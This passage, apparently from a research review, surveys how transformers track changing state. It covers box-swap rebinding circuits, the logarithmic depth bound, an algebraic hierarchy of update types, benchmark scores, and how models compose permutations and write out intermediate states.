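The closest follow-up, Oh and Demberg's *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), studies an operation that doesn't name any objects. Four instruction-tuned models were given a list of three boxes and their contents, such as a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. The next sentence tells the model to swap the items of two boxes, and a question about one of them follows. After a swap of R and S, Box R contains the sock, but no single sentence puts the sock in Box R.

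This removes the feature that Tang and colleagues suspected made models less likely to keep an inventory of box contents, but the models still don't seem to keep one. Oh and Demberg patched vectors between prompts instead of training probes, so their evidence doesn't depend on whether a linear probe can decode the state. Patching at the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, and only on questions about one of the boxes. Patching at the final colon, just before the answer, had a stronger effect on questions about all three. Some information about the swap is present before the question, but the model apparently computes most of the result afterwards.

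They propose that the model keeps the rabbit and the sock tied to their original boxes and uses the swap to redirect the lookup. When the question names Box R, the model replaces the pointer for R with the pointer for S, then fetches the object from S's original clause.

The circuits they found are small.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | All heads | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, random heads |
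|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 38 | 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-12B | 83 | 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3B | 42 | 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-8B | 40 | 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The scoring is lenient because an answer counts as correct if the right object scores higher than the other candidate objects, even if another word in the vocabulary scores higher still. Random heads therefore get about a third of the answers right by chance. The circuits clearly do better than that, but in three of the four models they fall slightly short of the full model. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that they may have missed backup heads.

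The details also vary between models. In Gemma-9B, changing the pointer on the query side of the attention heads redirected the lookup, and changing the keys to match largely cancelled the effect. In the Llama models, most of the information was in the keys. So these models may share the strategy even though no single circuit implements it.

This is the best evidence so far that a small set of heads can handle an update as well as a lookup, but it covers only one relevant swap. Adding two more boxes and a distractor swap gave similar results for information flow, but Oh and Demberg leave PUT, REMOVE and sequences of swaps to future work. If the prompt swaps R with S and then S with T, the rabbit moves from Box R to Box T. To find it, the model has to redirect the lookup twice, from T to S and then from S to R.

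## Updates that depend on earlier updates

In Oh and Demberg's prompts, a model can handle the one relevant swap by redirecting a single lookup. After several swaps, no sentence in the prompt states where an object is, and whether a swap affects that object depends on where the earlier swaps left it. So a model can't pick out the relevant sentences first and combine them later. Some long series of updates don't have this dependence, so the number of updates alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

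### Overwriting and swapping

Suppose a program contains the line `x = 4` and, much later, the line `x = 2`. The final value of x is 2, whatever the earlier line assigned. A model can get the answer from the last assignment alone, but it has to tell which assignment came last, so the task is a little harder than looking up something the text states only once.

Suppose four cups in a row cover a coin, a key, a ring and a pin, and somebody swaps the cups four times.

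| Swap | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | key | ring | pin |
| 1 and 2 | key | coin | ring | pin |
| 2 and 3 | key | ring | coin | pin |
| 3 and 4 | key | ring | pin | coin |
| 1 and 3 | pin | ring | key | coin |

The coin ends at position 4. Without the first swap it would have ended at position 3, even though that swap involves neither position.

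Working through the table takes four steps, and each step depends on the one before. But one can also combine swaps without knowing what is under the cups. The next table shows where each pair of swaps moves whatever is at each position.

| Position before | After the first two swaps | After the last two swaps | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
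| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle columns are independent, so a system with enough parallel capacity can work out both at once and then combine them. The coin starts at 1, the first pair of swaps moves it to 3, and the second pair moves whatever is at 3 to 4. Four swaps need two rounds of combining, eight need three, and $n$ need about $\log_2 n$, so a thousand need ten.

### How many layers a chain of updates needs

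A transformer processes all positions of a prompt in parallel within each layer, so it could carry out one round per layer. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, turn this idea into a lower bound. They draw every state as a node, with an arrow to each later state that depends on it directly. If the longest chain has $n$ arrows, the model needs at least

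$$L_{\min} = \lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

attention layers. One layer lets each node collect information from one step back. In the next layer, a node can collect from another node that has already done this, which extends its reach to three steps. After $L$ layers, the reach is $2^L - 1$ steps. Three layers therefore cover a chain of exactly 7 changes, and ten layers cover exactly 1,023. One more change would require another layer in either case.

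Only changes that depend on each other count towards $n$. Twelve operations on twelve unrelated objects don't form a chain of twelve.

Fagnou and colleagues tested the bound on small transformers that they trained from scratch. In one task, the model had to follow chains of references, up to 15 steps long, through a list of numbers. They also made a version of the box task in which every move has the form "Move the contents of Box H to Box F", without naming the objects. These prompts had up to 31 operations, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the contents of every box.

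| Layers | Chains of numbers (bound: 4 layers) | Boxes (bound: up to 5 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | – |
| 2 | 77.6% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 97.0% |

Accuracy rises gradually and doesn't jump at the predicted depth. This is compatible with the bound, because many of the test cases involve shorter chains, but it would also fit the vaguer claim that deeper models do better. More direct support comes from a modified attention layer that can follow a whole chain at once. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $A^2$ contains the weights of two-step paths, $A^3$ those of three-step paths, and so on. The modified layer computes

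$$Y = (1-\gamma)\left(A + \gamma A^2 + \gamma^2 A^3 + \dots\right)V,$$

where $V$ holds the value vectors and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A two-layer model with this change scored 99.1% on the boxes, more than the ordinary five-layer model. Following chains does seem to have been what limited the shallow models.

The bound assumes that a layer can connect only states that depend on each other directly. Fagnou and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could instead gather information about the whole sequence, which the MLP would then have to untangle. They expect this to be inefficient in most models and didn't observe it in theirs, but it works very well for some updates. If a light starts off, whether it is on after 1,023 flips of a switch depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, so a model can count the flips without tracking the state after each one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark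 for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an eight-layer construction that can do this at any length. For 1,023 flips, that is two layers fewer than the bound. The construction requires the model's internal numbers to be more precise for longer inputs.

Having enough layers doesn't guarantee success either. By this bound, Llama-7B's 32 layers could be enough for a chain of more than four billion changes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove a guarantee for regular languages, a class of problems that includes tracking any system with a fixed, finite number of states. For each such problem, some transformer with $d$ layers can handle every input of up to $2^{(d-9)/4}$ symbols, which is 53 symbols for 32 layers. These results don't settle whether 32 layers are enough for lengths between 53 and four billion, and training may not find the best solution in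 any case. Still, as *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out, Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments suggest that for some of these problems, trained models may need a depth that grows with the logarithm of the length.

### Four levels of update

The light switch, the variable x and the cups all involve long series of changes, but they put different demands on a model. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts such problems into four levels, and each level includes those above it in the table.

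| Level | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable assignment | `let x = 4` | A variable gets one value and keeps it |
| Overwriting | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | A new value replaces the old one |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | The new value depends on the variable's old value |
| Reference | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | The new value depends on other variables |

The levels come from algebra. Two updates in a row amount to another update, so a system's possible updates form a *monoid*, a set with a rule for combining any two members and one member that changes nothing. In 1965, Krohn and Rhodes proved that every finite monoid breaks down into a few kinds of building block. Immutable assignment needs only a block that can change once and then stays fixed. Overwriting needs a "flip-flop", where the later of two writes replaces the earlier one. Self-reference adds counters that return to zero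 after a prime number of steps, and reference adds reorderings that no combination of flip-flops and counters can reproduce.

Reorderings of that last kind require at least five objects, so strictly speaking, the four cups belong with self-reference. A fifth cup would move them to the hardest level.

The paper doesn't classify the box task. The version that Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B fits best under immutable assignment, because the list fills each box once and nothing changes afterwards. Tang and colleagues' prompts with named objects are closer to overwriting, because the last sentence that mentions an object normally gives its location. Moving the entire contents of a box without naming them requires reference. If this mapping is right, the 72-node circuit is evidence about the easiest of the four levels.

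### What transformers can express

Theorists have worked out which levels a single transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle correctly at every input length. The answer depends on how precisely the model stores numbers and how it distributes its attention.

| Idealized transformer | What it can track at every length |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (softmax) attention, fixed precision | Immutable assignment only |
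| Ordinary attention, with extra precision when adding up what it attends to | More than immutable assignment, but not all overwriting |
| Ordinary attention, with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | At most self-reference; nobody knows whether it covers all of it |
| Attention split equally among the best matches, with the same growing precision | Exactly self-reference |

The last two rows also assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can solve, and NC¹ allows depth to grow logarithmically. Most of this hierarchy is sensitive to such details. For instance, even a fixed-precision transformer can do some overwriting with standard floating-point addition.

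To handle overwriting, a model only has to find the latest assignment. The paper's construction does this with a score that ranks every position by how recent it is, but a score with a fixed number of digits can't rank arbitrarily many positions. This limit may not matter for prompts of ordinary length.

Even when a transformer can represent a solution, training may not find it. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) describe two nearly identical-looking tasks. In one, a model has to recognize strings made of the pieces "ab" and "bbaa", and in the other, strings made of "ab" and "aabb". Transformers can generalize to longer strings much better on one task than on the other, and earlier theories don't explain why.

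### How models score at each level

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, varies the kind of update while keeping most other things equal. Each problem starts as a series of swaps and overwrites. The researchers create the self-reference version by replacing every copy from another variable with an increment that has the same result. In the overwriting version, they replace each of these copies with the copied value itself. In the immutable assignment version, every assignment, including the overwrites, sets the variable to its initial value. All four versions of a problem have the same number of variables and assignments, and problems range from 8 to 64,000 assignments.

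The replacements reduce the number of steps that can affect the final answer. In the median problem with self-reference or reference, changing a variable's value could alter the answer at about three quarters of the steps. With immutable assignment or overwriting, the figure is 8%.

| Level | Transformers trained on the task | Open 7B models | Four frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable assignment | Learn it, but fail on much longer inputs | Do well | Do well |
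| Overwriting | Learn it, but fail on much longer inputs | About 90% | Do well |
| Self-reference | Fail beyond the training lengths | No robust solution | Fall to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| Reference | Don't fully learn it even at the training lengths | At chance at every length | Fall to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

The transformers in the second column have 275 million parameters and were trained on 8 to 256 assignments. On the levels they learned, the better of two designs kept working up to roughly ten times the training length. Recurrent networks of the same size, which update a stored state at every token, generalized perfectly on all levels except reference, so length alone doesn't make the benchmark impossible.

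The open models are two versions of Olmo 3, one of them a hybrid with recurrent layers. They chose among five final states, so "at chance" means about 20%. Their scores are also generous, because they come from the best of six wordings of each problem. Small models could be almost perfect on immutable assignments in one wording and near chance when the same assignments appeared as instructions for a spreadsheet. Even at this easiest level, accuracy therefore depends on the wording as well as the structure of the updates.

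The frontier models are Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and they had to write out the final state themselves. Judging by the median problem, which has 49 assignments and a little over 1,200 tokens, their accuracy falls to chance only after several hundred assignments or more, far more than any problem in the box task requires. The paper doesn't report how much intermediate work the models wrote down before answering, so it is hard to compare these failures with the limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass.

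*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) converted reorderings into programs that occasionally print the value of a variable. Recurrent networks of a suitable type learned to track the variables, but transformers still failed, even with the problem in code.

### How trained models compose permutations

Transformers can nevertheless learn to compose updates when the sequences are short enough. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of 100 permutations, each rearranging three or five objects, to predict the arrangement after every permutation. They used 90% of a million sequences for training. In most experiments they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text, but they also tried other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, both pretrained and trained from scratch.

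To find out how the models computed the answer, the researchers made a second version of each sequence with a different first permutation. They ran the model on the altered sequence and, at one layer, restored the original activations from the start up to some position. They then checked how much of the sequence they had to restore before the model gave the original answer. Four possible algorithms would produce different patterns of results.

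| Algorithm | How it works | How far one has to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Adds one permutation per layer | About one position further at each layer |
| Parallel | Finds the answer in a fixed number of layers | A short way in early layers, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring stretches, as with the pairs of swaps | Twice as far at each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity early, then combines stretches for the rest | The whole sequence for parity after the early layers, twice as far at each layer for the rest |

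Under the ideal associative algorithm, with 16 permutations, one would have to restore 1 position at the input, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 positions after each successive layer. This is because the vector at each position after layer $l$ encodes the combined effect of the last $2^l$ permutations, so information about the first permutation has spread to the first $2^l$ positions.

A permutation's *parity* is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. A model can find the parity of a whole sequence by checking whether it contains an even or an odd number of odd permutations. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. In a model that uses this shortcut, restoring part of the sequence at a middle layer can recover everything about the original answer except its parity, so the model's output shifts only partway towards that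 answer.

Every model that Li and colleagues analyzed in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of a fully parallel solution, even for three objects, where a fully parallel solution exists in theory. Probes gave the same classification as patching, which makes it more convincing because the two methods are different. In both types of model, the share of sequences whose final state a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, but probes could read parity in early layers only in the parity-associative models. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary signs of an algorithm and don't prove that a model implements it exactly.

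Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the one with parity. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Models with the associative algorithm usually handled longer sequences better.

It isn't known whether models use either algorithm on ordinary text. In the box task, where each operation names the objects involved, the models Tang and colleagues studied gathered the relevant sentences in parallel instead.

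### A regular algorithm without a small circuit

Under the associative algorithm, whether a circuit looks compact or diffuse depends on how its parts are counted. Composing 100 permutations takes 99 combinations, spread over seven layers and most of the sequence. An ideal model would have one head in each of those layers to bring two neighbouring stretches of the sequence together, and an MLP to combine them. Its circuit for the final answer alone would have 99 nodes if each head were counted separately at each position, as in the Llama-7B study, but only seven distinct heads. For 1,000 permutations, the circuit would need 999 nodes but only ten heads.

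A search that expects a fixed set of nodes might therefore return a large, length-dependent circuit and miss the simple rule behind it. Failing to find a small set of heads doesn't show that a computation is made of unrelated parts, which matters for the diffuseness view. The patching pattern in Li and colleagues' models is spread out but regular enough to predict which positions will matter at each layer.

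Li and colleagues traced the strongest attention links in an associative model and found a tree-like pattern. Unlike the ideal model, it had redundant and crossing links, perhaps because several trees overlap. They didn't search for a minimal set of heads or ablate such a set, so the number of heads that a trained model needs is unknown and could be well above seven.

Parts of the computation may also be easier to localize than the whole. The parity-associative models had early "parity heads" that attended mostly to odd permutations. In one model for three objects, a single head favoured odd permutations at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models exceeded 5.9%. The steps after finding the parity are less clear. The models' representations of the remaining information differed between training runs, and Li and colleagues suspect that the mechanism for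 combining it relies partly on heuristics or memorization.

### Writing the state down

A model can avoid much of this composition by writing out the state after each update. In the cup example, once the text contains "key, coin, ring, pin", the model needs only that line and the next swap to produce "key, ring, coin, pin". It never has to work through more than one swap in a single pass, although the chain of updates is as long as before.

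In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied which components carry out these steps. They trained small GPT-2-like transformers on sequences of updates to a system with 60 possible states. In the hardest of three versions, the states are the even reorderings of five objects. Ordinary transformers lost accuracy as the sequences grew longer. Transformers that wrote down every intermediate state learned the task almost perfectly, on sequences with up to 100 times as many updates as the model had layers.

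When Zhang and colleagues patched one component at a time, MLP layers had by far the largest effects. The first-layer MLP mattered at the position of the next update, and the MLPs in the last few layers mattered at the latest written state. The final MLP layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Attention heads had little effect when patched, although some consistently carried the next update to the position where the model needed it. Most of this circuit stayed the same from one step to the next.

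Zhang and colleagues could also interpret most neurons in the final MLP layer, matching 90.0% of them to a particular resulting state. There are 60 states and 60 possible updates, so 60 of the 3,600 combinations lead to each state. Each matched neuron was active mainly on the combinations that lead to its state, so different neurons signal different results, regardless of which combination produced them.

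The circuit in Llama-7B may be small because the search was confined to attention heads, one of six possible reasons. Such a search would have found how the next update reaches the right position but missed most of the computation.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest state the model had written with a false one, accuracy on the next step fell to 0.017. False states further back made almost no difference. The model evidently continues from the last state it wrote, so one mistake can make every later state wrong. Training on sequences that contained such mistakes raised accuracy to 0.896, apparently because the model learned to recover the correct previous state from its own earlier activations.

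A model can also compose some updates internally. After a model was trained on sequences with missing steps, probes could read the next three states before it had written any of them. The more distant states became readable in later layers, as if the model were working ahead by a step or two.

Writing out the steps doesn't remove the problem of length either. Models trained on sequences of up to 20 updates were 98.3% accurate at 21 updates, 52.7% at 23 and 8.8% at 25, and by 30 they failed completely. Each step is no harder at the end of a long sequence than at the beginning, so the model may be losing track of which update comes next. Zhang and colleagues found that the active neurons became less reliable during the last few steps, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

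In the box task, writing out the contents of all seven boxes after every operation would turn the final question into a lookup in the latest list. Every new list would repeat the box labels, so the model would also have to find the most recent list. This is a form of overwriting, and it is harder than the prompts on which Prakash and colleagues found the circuit. Nobody seems to have tested whether Llama-7B would use the circuit's 72 nodes for this lookup.
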